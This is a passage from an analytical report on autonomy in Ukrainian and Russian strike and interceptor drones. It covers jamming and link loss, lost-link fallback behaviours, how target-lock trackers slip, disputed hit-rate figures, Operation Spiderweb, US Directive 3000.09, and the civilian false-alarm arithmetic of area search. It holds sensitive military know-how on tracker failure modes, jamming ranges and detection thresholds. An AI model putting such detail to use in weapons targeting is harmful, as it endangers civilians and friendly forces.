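UNN called electronic warfare one of the main drivers of autonomous systems. A radio contest that ran in seconds would seem to add to the pressure for autonomy, because developers who need days or weeks to update a drone's software could not respond in time. So far, the evidence for a contest that fast comes from simulations and laboratories. Secret describes a slower contest, in which programming can change overnight but new hardware takes many months.

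Even if the contest did run in seconds, that would be a reason to automate the radio. A program can choose channels while the pilot still chooses the target, and a wrong channel usually means only a lost message. If the program keeps the link working, there is also less reason to let software choose targets.

It removes more of that reason the closer to the target the link survives. In the earlier example of a 10 W jammer beside the target, a link on a fixed channel failed 2.5 km out, and one spread over ten channels lasted until about 1 km. With 16 channels, and hops so unpredictable that the jammer has to cover them all, the link would last until about 770 m. The drone would still lose its link before the last few hundred metres, where terminal homing can take over. Choosing channels differently would not help further, because the jammer already covers all of them.

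A receiver that cancels the jamming could close the rest of the gap without machine learning. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming-Resistant UAV Communications*, built a two-antenna receiver that decoded a signal through jamming 10,000 times stronger. With that tolerance, the link in the example would last until about 320 m from the target, even if the radio stayed on one channel. A two-antenna receiver can usually cancel only one jammer, so several jammers around a target would defeat it.

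A link that adapts well therefore weakens the case for area search more than the case for terminal homing. It keeps the pilot connected for longer, perhaps long enough to choose a target, but the jammer's advantage still grows over the last stretch of the flight, where homing is most useful. A jammer that learns strengthens the case for onboard guidance because it makes link failures harder to predict. A commander who cannot tell where links will fail has a reason to fit guidance to every drone as a precaution, even if most flights never use it.

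If drones carry such a fallback, the radio also affects how often they fly without a pilot. Lundgren and Wood's warning about testing concerns weapons that change their own programs in the field. A radio that learns in flight may change nothing in the targeting software, but if that software takes over when the link fails, the radio's learning helps determine when and where that happens. Testing the targeting software alone would miss this.

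## Reasons for autonomy that do not depend on jamming

If drones had control links that could not be jammed, blocked by hills or slowed by distance, militaries would no longer need onboard guidance as a fallback. They would still be short of pilots, though, and their pilots would still sometimes miss. Ukrainian officers and developers give several reasons for automating drones that concern people, speed and money, though some of these also depend on the radio link.

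### Too few soldiers

CSIS calls Ukraine's aim of replacing soldiers with machines an "existential necessity", although Ukraine had not set out this aim in a written strategy at the time of the study.

Remote control, with little autonomy, has already moved many soldiers out of direct contact with the enemy. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position with no infantry, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. DroneXL (2026), citing a profile in The Economist, reported that the drone forces under Robert Brovdi make up 2 percent of the Ukrainian army and spend $878 on materiel per kill. People fly most of these drones by hand, so the savings come from using drones rather than from autonomy.

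Autonomy can save further labour by reducing the number of flights. The people CSIS interviewed said drones with onboard guidance often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. If each attempt took a crew 20 minutes, including preparation, a target would take about half an hour instead of almost three hours.

Autonomy can also let one person handle several drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus described this as a significant advantage for a short-handed army. The amount of pilot time saved depends on which part of the flight the software takes over. A 10 km flight at 60 km/h lasts ten minutes, and terminal homing over the last 500 m frees the pilot for only 30 seconds. If software also flew the route, and the pilot needed a minute and a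 half to find and choose a target, one pilot could in principle handle six drones that arrived in turn.

The need for a pilot to choose each target would then limit how many drones one pilot could handle, so a commander who wanted to raise that number would have a reason to let software choose. That reason would remain even with a perfect link, which would also make it easier to supervise several drones. So far this is mostly a plan. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms, and the interceptor pilots described below still fly one mission at a time.

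### Scarce skill

An FPV pilot controls the drone's tilt, turn and throttle by hand all the way to impact, while a camera drone such as the Mavic does much of this itself. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. An ordinary pilot therefore needs roughly seven to ten drones per hit, and a very good one needs two or three. Both groups fly against Russian jamming, so many of the misses would probably remain even with a perfect link. The comparison is rough, because the best pilots may also have better radios and easier targets.

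Delay in the control link causes some of what looks like poor flying. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among pilots' difficulties, and a truck at 50 km/h covers 28 to 42 m in that time. Even without the delay, the pilot would have to predict where a turning vehicle was going.

CSIS reports that training on drones with autonomous features now takes between 30 minutes and a day, down from extensive flight hours. That time seems to cover only the automated functions, not the whole job. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot usually still flies the drone to the target area and finds the target, and drone schools teach manual flying alongside the automated modes.

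Russia is short of skilled pilots too. Its drone branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026, but was missing its monthly recruitment quotas, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Rubicon, the Russian Defence Ministry's elite drone centre, lowered its standards to grow and had permission to take drone crews from ordinary regiments. Ukraine's elite drone units likewise took many of the best pilots from its ordinary brigades. Software that flies the last stretch to the target is probably most useful to the brigades that lost those pilots.

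### Hunted pilots and distant targets

Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in the spring of 2026, and its combat units typically attack Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said drones were easy to replace but pilots were hard to replace. According to the Ukrainian news site prm.ua, Rubicon uses surveillance drones and radio reconnaissance to find operators up to 10 km from the front, and Ukrainian crews respond by hiding better and changing launch sites.

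The danger to pilots is a reason to move them farther back, which more autonomy would allow. A drone that flew in radio silence would also not give away their position. Long-distance links can move pilots back too, and several Ukrainian companies already sell systems for flying interceptors from Kyiv. Neither approach protects the people who arm and launch short-range drones, because they have to stay within the drone's range of the target.

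Long flights favour automation because a pilot steering by hand would have to concentrate for hours. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, has struck targets more than 1,250 km away, a flight of over eight hours at 150 km/h. Long-range drones typically follow routes of more than 1,000 points that planners lay out to avoid Russian air defences, and a computer can follow such a route whether or not the link works. However, CSIS found that a person mostly flew the Lyutyi's final approach. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the drone kept its link at that distance.

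The Hornet, an attack drone with a range of up to 150 km, uses onboard autonomy even though its satellite link lasts almost until it reaches the target. Its software identifies and ranks possible targets, and an operator approves one over Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet relaying the German newspaper BILD. The recognition software is thus useful while the link works, because it searches the video for the operator. In a steep dive or sharp turn, the antenna can lose the satellites, as El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explained, and onboard homing then guides the drone. Euromaidan Press puts the Hornet's usual altitude at 300 to 500 m and its dive speed at 200 to 300 km/h, so a near-vertical dive would last less than ten seconds. Users can also lose a link without jamming when the provider cuts off access, as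 SpaceX did to Russian users of Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War said the block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply lines.

### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones are the best test of what drives automation when jamming matters less. They chase Russian attack drones over Ukrainian-held territory, where the pilot is usually much closer to the interceptor than any Russian jammer on the ground. Ukraine began using them on a large scale in August 2025, with people steering them without AI.

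*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a Spanish-language New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, describes a forest test of the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. The target was a replica of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds and launches at Ukrainian cities. The interceptor's software, which SkyFall had trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, spotted the replica long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen. The pilot steered closer until the replica's outline was clear, told the software to follow the target and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was near enough, the pilot gave the final order to strike.

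SkyFall counted only dozens of AI-assisted hits between November 2025 and that test, among thousands of interceptions. According to SOFX, the company told a Ukrainian news agency in June 2026 that its P1-Sun drones had downed more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives about the same total for all Ukrainian interceptors by May, so SkyFall's claim may be too high. On either count, AI helped with at most a few percent of the hits. Interceptors flown by hand were good enough against propeller-driven drones, and the pressure to automate came mainly from workload. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough pilots, who are on duty around the clock.

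The speed of jet-powered drones added to the pressure for autonomy. Russia launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, Harasym and colleagues report. Faster drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). SkyFall's newer JetKiller interceptor reaches 370 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 cruises at about 400 km/h, so the JetKiller cannot catch it from behind and has to meet it from the front or side.

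Marc Lange, who says he tests such systems, calculates that an interceptor at 250 km/h and a Geran-4 close head-on at 650 km/h, or about 180 m per second. He doubts that anyone can steer a small drone into a target of half a square metre at that speed. A pilot who first saw the target at 1 km would have five and a half seconds before the two met. Even with a perfect link, a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something seen, and in that time the gap closes by 45 m.

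The case for autonomy in gun turrets also doesn't depend on jamming, because an operator can control a turret by cable, without radio. Yurii Butusov, who commands a drone company in Ukraine's National Guard, argued in December 2026 that machine-gun turrets should already have AI control and automatic tracking, according to UA.News' *Butusow stwierdził, że rozwój obrony przeciwlotniczej na Ukrainie pozostaje w tyle*.

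*A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes Zirka, a Ukrainian interceptor that shot down a jet-powered drone. Zirka's vision software detects the target, tracks it and steers towards it, leaving the crew mostly to manage the closing speed. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* reported that Ukraine had shot down 57 percent of jet-powered drones as of late September 2026. In the last week of November, Ukraine destroyed 77.4 percent of 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 percent of other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Aircraft, missiles, electronic warfare and gun crews all contributed, so the rise does not show how much AI guidance added.

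Interceptors can also go further towards full autonomy because their targets carry no people. MaXon, a Ukrainian start-up, has automated 95 percent of the interception process, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister. An operator still selects the target and authorises the attack before the software takes over. SkyFall told Varenikova it was testing interceptors that launch by themselves when radar detects a raid. If such an interceptor also picked its target, it would be an autonomous weapon, even though the target is a machine. It could still hit a Ukrainian F-16 by mistake, since F-16s hunt the same drones.

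### What holds autonomy back

Onboard autonomy raises the price of each drone but can lower the cost per target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a homing module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and a target takes eight or nine of them, or about $4,250. With a $100 module, each drone costs $600, and seven cost $4,200. The module would pay for itself if it saved one or two drones per target, and CSIS's figures imply that it saves about seven.

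Ukraine bought few AI-enhanced drones in 2024, which suggests that the saving was smaller or harder to achieve than claimed. Part of the explanation is that fitting a module takes work. ZIR's, for example, takes several weeks to a month to integrate with a new type of drone. The savings estimates come from manufacturers and units that use the technology, and they may also be too high. Adoption has since grown, and a former drone operator quoted by El HuffPost in August 2026 said that many Ukrainian drones now had target lock.

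Searching for targets takes better cameras and more computing than homing on one that a pilot has marked. A National Guard programmer with the call sign Jack told Euromaidan Press that recognition becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide, so good cameras matter as much as software, and thermal ones are expensive. More computing also adds weight and draws power, which reduces the explosives a drone can carry and its range. Developers mostly use the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, because neither side can justify an expensive board on a drone that flies once.

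Software also misses targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even though developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks. The German company Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. That figure appears to be the model's own confidence score, which does not measure how many targets the model misses or how often it is wrong.

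The third factor slowing the move to autonomy is the fear of hitting one's own side. Both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and their infantry are even harder to tell apart. During SkyFall's test, staff walked around the clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and the software locked onto one of them and waited for the pilot's order. The test showed that the software could find a person, but not that it could tell which side he was on.

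### If jamming eased

Jet-powered drones would be just as fast if control links improved, so interceptors and gun turrets would keep becoming more automatic. Pilots would also still be scarce, so militaries would still want software that flies the route and follows a chosen target. Homing modules would save less per target, because jamming would cause fewer misses, but a cheap one could still be worth buying for ordinary pilots. Operator safety and long range would be much weaker reasons for autonomy, since a pilot with a reliable long-distance link could sit almost anywhere.

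Without jamming, the case for letting software choose ground targets would weaken most. When a jammer has cut the link, a drone that overlooks half the tanks in a field is still better than one that crashes. When the link works, a pilot sees more than the software and is less likely to attack friendly troops. The only remaining reason to use the software would be to let one person direct many drones. The strength of that reason would depend on how long the operator takes to choose each target and how many mistakes the army would accept to save that time.

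## What a strike drone does when the control link is lost

When a drone loses its control link, its battery and flight computer still work. It then follows its lost-link behaviour, which its developers programmed before take-off. If they programmed no useful response, the drone crashes or drifts off course.

The software first has to detect the loss. Radio links often drop out briefly, so a flight computer normally waits for a set interval without a valid command before it reacts. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers 25 m during each second of waiting. A shorter interval would reduce that distance, but the drone would then abort some flights that the pilot could have saved once the link returned.

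How much control the pilot keeps also depends on which link has failed. A pilot who loses only the video link can no longer see the target but can still order the drone to break off. If only the command link fails, the pilot may watch the whole attack without being able to stop it.

### The possible behaviours

| Lost-link behaviour | Who chose the target, and when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
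| Land | Nobody; there is no attack | An armed drone comes down wherever it happens to be, and the enemy may recover it |
| Hover and wait | Nobody, unless the link returns and the pilot picks one | The battery runs out, or the drone drifts with the wind if it has no satellite navigation |
| Return to the launch site | Nobody | A live warhead flies towards its own crew, or a false satellite position sends it elsewhere |
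| Destroy itself | Nobody | Fragments fall on whatever is below, and a passing dropout can waste a drone |
| Fly on to a fixed point | A person chose the place, usually before launch | The target has left, or other people have arrived |
| Finish an attack on a locked target | A person marked an object on the video shortly before the link failed | The software follows the wrong object, and nobody can call off the attack |
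| Search for a target | Software chooses after the link has failed, within limits that a person set before launch | The software mistakes a civilian or friendly object for a target |

Landing, hovering and returning work well for unarmed drones, and makers of camera drones offer them as standard settings, but they are less suitable for a drone with a live warhead. Returning is especially risky near the front because the drone's path can lead the enemy to the crew, and Russia's Rubicon units already hunt drone crews.

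The return procedure can also fail. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unarmed US Navy helicopter drone, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It did not follow its programmed return procedure and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. Near the front, a crew that has lost both links usually can't learn where its drone came down, so many similar failures there probably go unrecorded.

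Self-destruction is more common in weapons that fly over friendly ground. The Blaze, an interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, uses radar and computer vision to lock onto a target, and a person confirms each attack. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Business Insider, reported that the Blaze destroys itself if it loses its link. Its maker chose this fallback even though the Blaze has most of what it would need to finish an attack alone, so better onboard guidance does not by itself determine what a drone does without its link.

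Flying on to a fixed point works for targets that don't move. A fuel depot will still be there an hour later, but a truck may have driven off and a bus may have parked in its place.

Of these behaviours, only searching leaves the choice of target to software, so a strike without a link doesn't prove that software chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts called it fully autonomous because it attacked without a data connection to an operator. Just Security notes that the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. The missing connection doesn't settle the dispute, because a drone can also finish an attack without a link on a target that a person marked earlier.

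### How target lock works

In terminal homing, the pilot flies close enough to see a target and marks it on the video. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like. In each new frame, it searches near the patch's last position for the best match and records the new position. The flight computer steers toward that position, so if the marked truck slides to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. It keeps correcting until impact.

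A tracker can follow a patch of pixels without recognizing what it shows, so it will follow a hedge as readily as a tank if the pilot marks the hedge. This is one reason target lock spread before area search. Bohdan Sas, a co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, called the final lock and guidance "relatively easy" to automate, according to UNIAN. He said developers could combine a free, widely used computer-vision library with a machine-learning algorithm.

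Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video of the sequence from the pilot's side. Russian forces had reportedly intercepted the drone's video signal, and the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express analysed the recording. The drone loses its command signal several times early in the flight and recovers. At 56 seconds a message asks the pilot to confirm a target, and at 1:02 the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot thus had a working link during the few seconds needed to mark the target. The footage does not show that the drone could have attacked if the signal had failed permanently a minute earlier. It also doesn't show that the crew lost its video feed, since the drone was still transmitting video for the Russians to intercept.

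Several products work in much the same way. With The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, the operator selects a target, and machine vision tracks it and completes the attack even if the link fails. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, sells software that lets the pilot pick a target through the drone's camera and then flies the rest of the way. Reuters reported in *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, published by The Christian Science Monitor, that NORDA had sold more than 15,000 copies by November 2024 and delivered over 10,000 of them. Ukraine said at the time that it could build 4 million drones a year.

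The ability to continue an attack after losing the control link is not specific to Ukraine or to cheap drones. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that circles before diving on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. Human operators still did most of the flying until the final dive.

Drones can need these fallbacks even without jamming. The Hornet can lose its satellite link when it dives steeply, but its crew can expect this and approve a target beforehand. A jammer can cut the link at any point, including before the pilot has found a target to mark.

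Homing software also guides drones whose control links are working. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says the operator of the LITAVR, a drone made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, controls only its speed in the last phase of flight. The ministry also says the system "identifies the target", which leaves it unclear whether the operator or the software initially chooses the target.

### How a lock goes wrong

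The first problem is that a distant target covers very few pixels. For example, if a camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture spans 800 m of ground at a distance of 400 m, and a 7 m tank seen from the side is about 6 pixels long. At 100 m, the tank would be about 22 pixels long. Six pixels are enough to show a dark speck on a pale road, but many other objects would look the same.

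One manufacturer found that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m, while CSIS reported that recognition had improved from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. The choice of lens may partly explain the difference. At 1 km, the tank would be only 2 pixels long through the 90-degree lens but about 8 through a 30-degree one. However, the narrower lens shows the pilot less of the surroundings, which makes it harder to fly and to find a target.

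The target can also disappear from view. A truck moving at 50 km/h travels about 28 m during two seconds behind trees. The software can estimate where the truck will reappear, but the estimate fails if the driver brakes or turns. The software may then start tracking whichever nearby object looks most similar to the truck.

Similar objects cause tracking errors even in plain view. Two trucks of the same model in a convoy may match the target almost equally well, and the lock can jump from one to the other as they cross in the picture. The mistake may not matter much if both trucks are military, but it matters a great deal if the lock jumps from an armoured car to a civilian van on the same road.

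The drone's approach also makes the target harder to track. Between 400 m and 40 m, the target becomes ten times larger in the picture, and details appear that were invisible when the pilot marked it. If the software keeps the original image patch, the match gets worse as the drone gets closer. If it keeps updating the patch, the patch can gradually take in the road or wall behind the target, until the software is following the background.

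Errors that are rare in any one frame can add up. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 480 during a 16-second approach. If the tracker's lock on its target had a 1-in-10,000 chance of slipping in each frame, it would slip on about 5 percent of approaches, and at 1 in 1,000, on about 38 percent. Real slips cluster in difficult moments, so this calculation only illustrates why a tracker that works well in a short clip may do worse over a whole approach.

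Finally, the software may track perfectly and still hit the wrong thing because the pilot marked the wrong object. A pilot might mistake a friendly vehicle for a Russian one on a grainy picture and realise the error a few seconds later. While the link works, the pilot can release the lock, or take over if the lock slips. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't correct either error before impact. Tests in which the pilot stays connected will therefore understate how often homing goes wrong after a link fails, unless the testers count every time the pilot had to step in.

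The software can reduce the risk of hitting the wrong object by abandoning the attack when the match becomes poor. Developers have to decide how poor a match to allow, and a stricter threshold also abandons more attacks that would have succeeded. They also have to choose another behaviour from the table for the drone to follow after it abandons the attack.

### Sixteen seconds or ten minutes

Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 400 m from a target that the pilot has already marked. It will hit or miss the target 16 seconds later. A person on foot moves about 22 m in that time, so someone could walk from a house to the targeted vehicle before the drone arrives, and nobody could call off the strike. But the road, the buildings and the other vehicles nearby will mostly be as they were in the last frame the pilot saw.

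Suppose the drone instead searches for ten minutes after losing its link, flying without human control for 37.5 times as long. At the same speed it flies 15 km, and if its camera covers a strip 200 m wide, it passes over as much as 3 square kilometres that the pilot may never have seen. The person on foot could walk 840 m in that time. The pilot's judgement about one vehicle on one road has little bearing on what the drone finds in the ninth minute.

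During the 16 seconds, the software only has to locate the marked object, but during the ten minutes it also has to judge whether each new object is a target. Every object it passes adds another chance of error.

Longer-range locks narrow the gap a little. A lock at 1 km leaves 40 seconds without human control, and a lock at 2 km leaves 80. Commanders have good reason to want these longer ranges, because the pilot must mark the target before a jammer cuts the link. In the earlier jamming example, even a link spread over ten channels failed about 1 km out. A drone that could lock only at 400 m would lose its link to the pilot before it could start homing, while one that could lock at 1 km would barely succeed. A longer lock range makes the drone harder to jam, but the pilot has to choose the target from a less detailed view.

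### How often homing drones hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raises the success rate of attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. It describes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent, they would be seven to eight times more likely to succeed.

These figures come from interviews, not from a controlled trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

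The hit rate without the software depends heavily on the pilot. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, that new pilots could hit as little as 10 percent of the time, and that jamming was the main problem. Going from 50 percent to 70 or 80 percent is an improvement of about half. The software would help beginners far more, which fits the case for giving it to brigades that have lost their best pilots.

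The same official predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach about 80 percent, close to the figure CSIS later reported. The drones may have performed as expected, or the people CSIS interviewed may have repeated a number already in circulation.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 45 of those hit. The homing software succeeded in 75 percent of its attacks, but only 45 percent of the launched drones hit anything. For a drone that relies on homing alone, the success rate per launch cannot exceed the share of flights on which a pilot marks a target. If 70 to 80 percent of all launches succeeded, early jamming, breakdowns, empty roads and tracking errors together caused no more than 20 to 30 percent of flights to fail. That would be surprisingly low for a front where crews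 have reported trouble with their links from the moment of launch. Euromaidan Press also points out that a drone that loses its link too early may fail before the automatic phase begins.

The crew also doesn't always know whether the drone hit. Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, told Reuters that heavy jamming around valuable targets meant the company could not always confirm strikes visually. He said its systems had definitely destroyed three tanks and had hit many supply targets. Suppose that of 100 attacks, 40 are confirmed hits, 20 are confirmed misses, and 40 are unknown. The hit rate is 40 percent if the unknowns count as misses, 67 percent if the unit leaves them out, and 80 percent if they count as hits. Drones that lose video in the last seconds are the most likely to have unknown results, and they are also the ones homing is meant to help.

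A drone that hits its target may also fail to destroy it. According to CSIS, these drones were not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expected them to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target. Euromaidan Press adds that the system in the intercepted video could not aim at the weak spots of a vehicle or fortification. The point of impact can decide whether a tank survives, so the share of targets destroyed would be lower than the share hit.

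A simple comparison with ordinary FPV drones could also understate how well the software works, if crews save their homing drones for the best-defended targets. Vovchuk said NORDA's software made it worthwhile to attack jammer-protected targets that had previously cost too much to hit.

The contrary reports come mostly from people who compare the software with good pilots. One Ukrainian officer said it missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. A Euromaidan Press headline about a Forbes report set the claimed 80 percent hit rate beside the judgement that human pilots "remain superior". Homing may still help, because finding a target is a different task from hitting one that somebody has already marked.

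Target lock probably raises the hit rate of drones that get within range of a jammed target, especially for ordinary pilots. The 70–80 percent figure is weak evidence of how much, and it does not measure the share of all launched drones that hit.

### The fallback in Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small quadcopters deep into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases, with pilots flying them remotely. Ukraine says the attack, which it called Operation Spiderweb, hit 41 aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) described a fallback for drones that lost their signal, and few other operations have a public account of one.

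Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* reports the SBU's statement that the operation combined AI algorithms with manual control by operators. Some drones lost their signal and switched to AI to carry out the mission along a planned route. According to UNIAN, Ukraine says these drones' warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets.

*Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, credits ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists use, with keeping the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. An autopilot that follows a stored route needs no machine learning. The paper also cites reports that the planners used AI, trained on old aircraft in museums, to prepare strikes on the weak spots of the Russian aircraft. It cautions that the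 full details were not yet known.

These accounts leave open who or what chose each aircraft after a link failed. If planners picked out a parked bomber before launch and the drone flew to that fixed point, a person chose the target. If the drone reached the airfield and used a trained model to recognise bombers, people had chosen the base and the type of aircraft, but software may have chosen the individual plane. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. That could fit either version, depending on what a drone did if its link failed before the operator selected a target.

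Both versions of the fallback were less risky on an air base than they would be on a road. Bombers are large and stay parked for long periods, and few civilian objects there look like them. Success against parked bombers is poor evidence that the fallback would work against vehicles moving through a village.

### The American rule on lost communications

American policy once addressed this situation explicitly. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the system would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could finish an attack on a tank that had already been selected but could not look for another.

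The sentence set a condition for the ordinary approval process. A weapon that did not meet the condition was still allowed if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's 2023 edition, which replaced it, omits the sentence. The corresponding paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the old edition, annotated the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He explains that a weapon with any autonomous mode must now go through the review, but he does not mention the missing sentence.

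The change makes little difference for a drone that developers deliberately program to search after losing its link. Such a drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval under both the 2012 and 2023 texts. The change also doesn't affect ordinary target lock, because both editions classify homing on an operator-selected target as semi-autonomous.

The change in wording matters more when a tracker's lock slips to another target. The 2012 sentence required a design that would not engage an unselected target after a link failure, so a tracker that jumped from a truck to a van would arguably have breached it. The test in the 2023 text is whether the weapon is *intended* to engage only what an operator selected. A drone with an unreliable tracker can meet that test, and the slip then counts as a failure. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure,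 but it requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which is looser than a rule written specifically for a lost link.

The 2023 edition also adds a limit on area to the 2012 text's limit on time, as Scharre points out. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must break off if it can't meet the limits. A homing drone might have 20 seconds after lock to complete its attack, while a searching drone would need an area limit as well as a time limit. Separate onboard software could enforce either limit.

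The White House memorandum of June set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a newer edition of the directive, which could restore the lost-link sentence or loosen the rules further. The directive binds only American forces. Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon on which to base such a rule, so what its drones do without a link depends on their developers and the units that buy and configure them.

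## From homing on a chosen target to searching an area

In terminal homing, a person chooses the target, while in area search a person gives the drone only a place and a list of things to attack there, and the software has to find one. People still make many of the decisions in area search, but they make them before launch and in general terms, without seeing what is in the area when the drone arrives.

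### What searching adds

The software first detects objects in the camera image and classifies them, giving each a label, such as "tank", and a score for how well the label fits. YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of neural networks, detects and classifies in a single pass over the image. If several objects match the target profile, a rule ranks them, for example tanks before trucks. The drone attacks the top-ranked object if its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise flies on.

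Developers and crews set the profile, the ranking rule and the threshold before launch. If a column of evacuees turns onto the road after take-off, the drone applies the same profile to their trucks as to the army's.

With a low threshold, a drone finds more real targets but also more things that resemble them. For most of a search, a high threshold has little downside, because the drone can pass over a doubtful object and look for a better one. Near the end of the battery, a high threshold may mean losing the drone without hitting anything. A developer who doesn't want to waste drones therefore has a reason to lower the threshold as the battery runs down, which would make the last minutes of a search the most dangerous for people below.

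Some of the targets Russian drones can recognise are publicly known because Ukrainians have read the data on captured drones. *Российские дроны с ИИ стали новым кошмаром для Киева* (2026) quotes at length a September 2026 account by Serhii Beskrestnov, better known as "Flash", who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology. The article was published by Ukraina.ru, a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing Russia ahead. In the data of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, Beskrestnov found object classes including tank, vehicle, railway and locomotive. He said the Russians run the fifth version of the YOLO object-detection model, a fairly old one, on a small Nvidia computer, and that their networks can also recognise soldiers by their weapons.

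The word he used for "vehicle" can mean any car or truck. If a profile uses it in that sense, the drone can attack a family car even when its network works perfectly. A profile that identifies soldiers by their weapons would also include an armed policeman.

Beskrestnov also said that storage on the V2U, another Russian drone, had grown from 128 GB to as much as 4 TB, and concluded that its neural networks were growing too. The added storage probably doesn't show that, because a YOLO network of that generation takes up a few hundred megabytes at most. The extra space more likely holds terrain images for navigation, or recorded video that developers can use for retraining.

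### How the choice of area sets the error rate

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with 2 military and 40 civilian vehicles, it will flag 1.8 military and 2 civilian vehicles on average, so fewer than half of the flagged vehicles are military. On ground near the trenches with 10 military and 5 civilian vehicles, the same software will flag 9 military and 0.25 civilian vehicles on average, so 97 percent of them are military.

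In general:

military share of flags = 1 / (1 + (false-alarm rate / detection rate) × (civilian vehicles / military vehicles))

At these rates, the detector is 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one. If an area has more than 18 civilian vehicles for each military one, most flagged vehicles will be civilian.

| Area and profile | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Military share of flags |
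|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road behind the front | 2 | 40 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Ground near the trenches | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 0.25 | 97% |
| The same road after the military vehicles have left | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| The same road, with any vehicle in the profile | 2 | 40 | 1.8 | 36 | 5% |

The third row shows what happens when the intelligence is out of date. A drone that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would hit a civilian one on 87 percent of flights, because that is the chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) that the detector flags at least one of the 40 civilian vehicles. A pilot with a working link could see that the army had gone.

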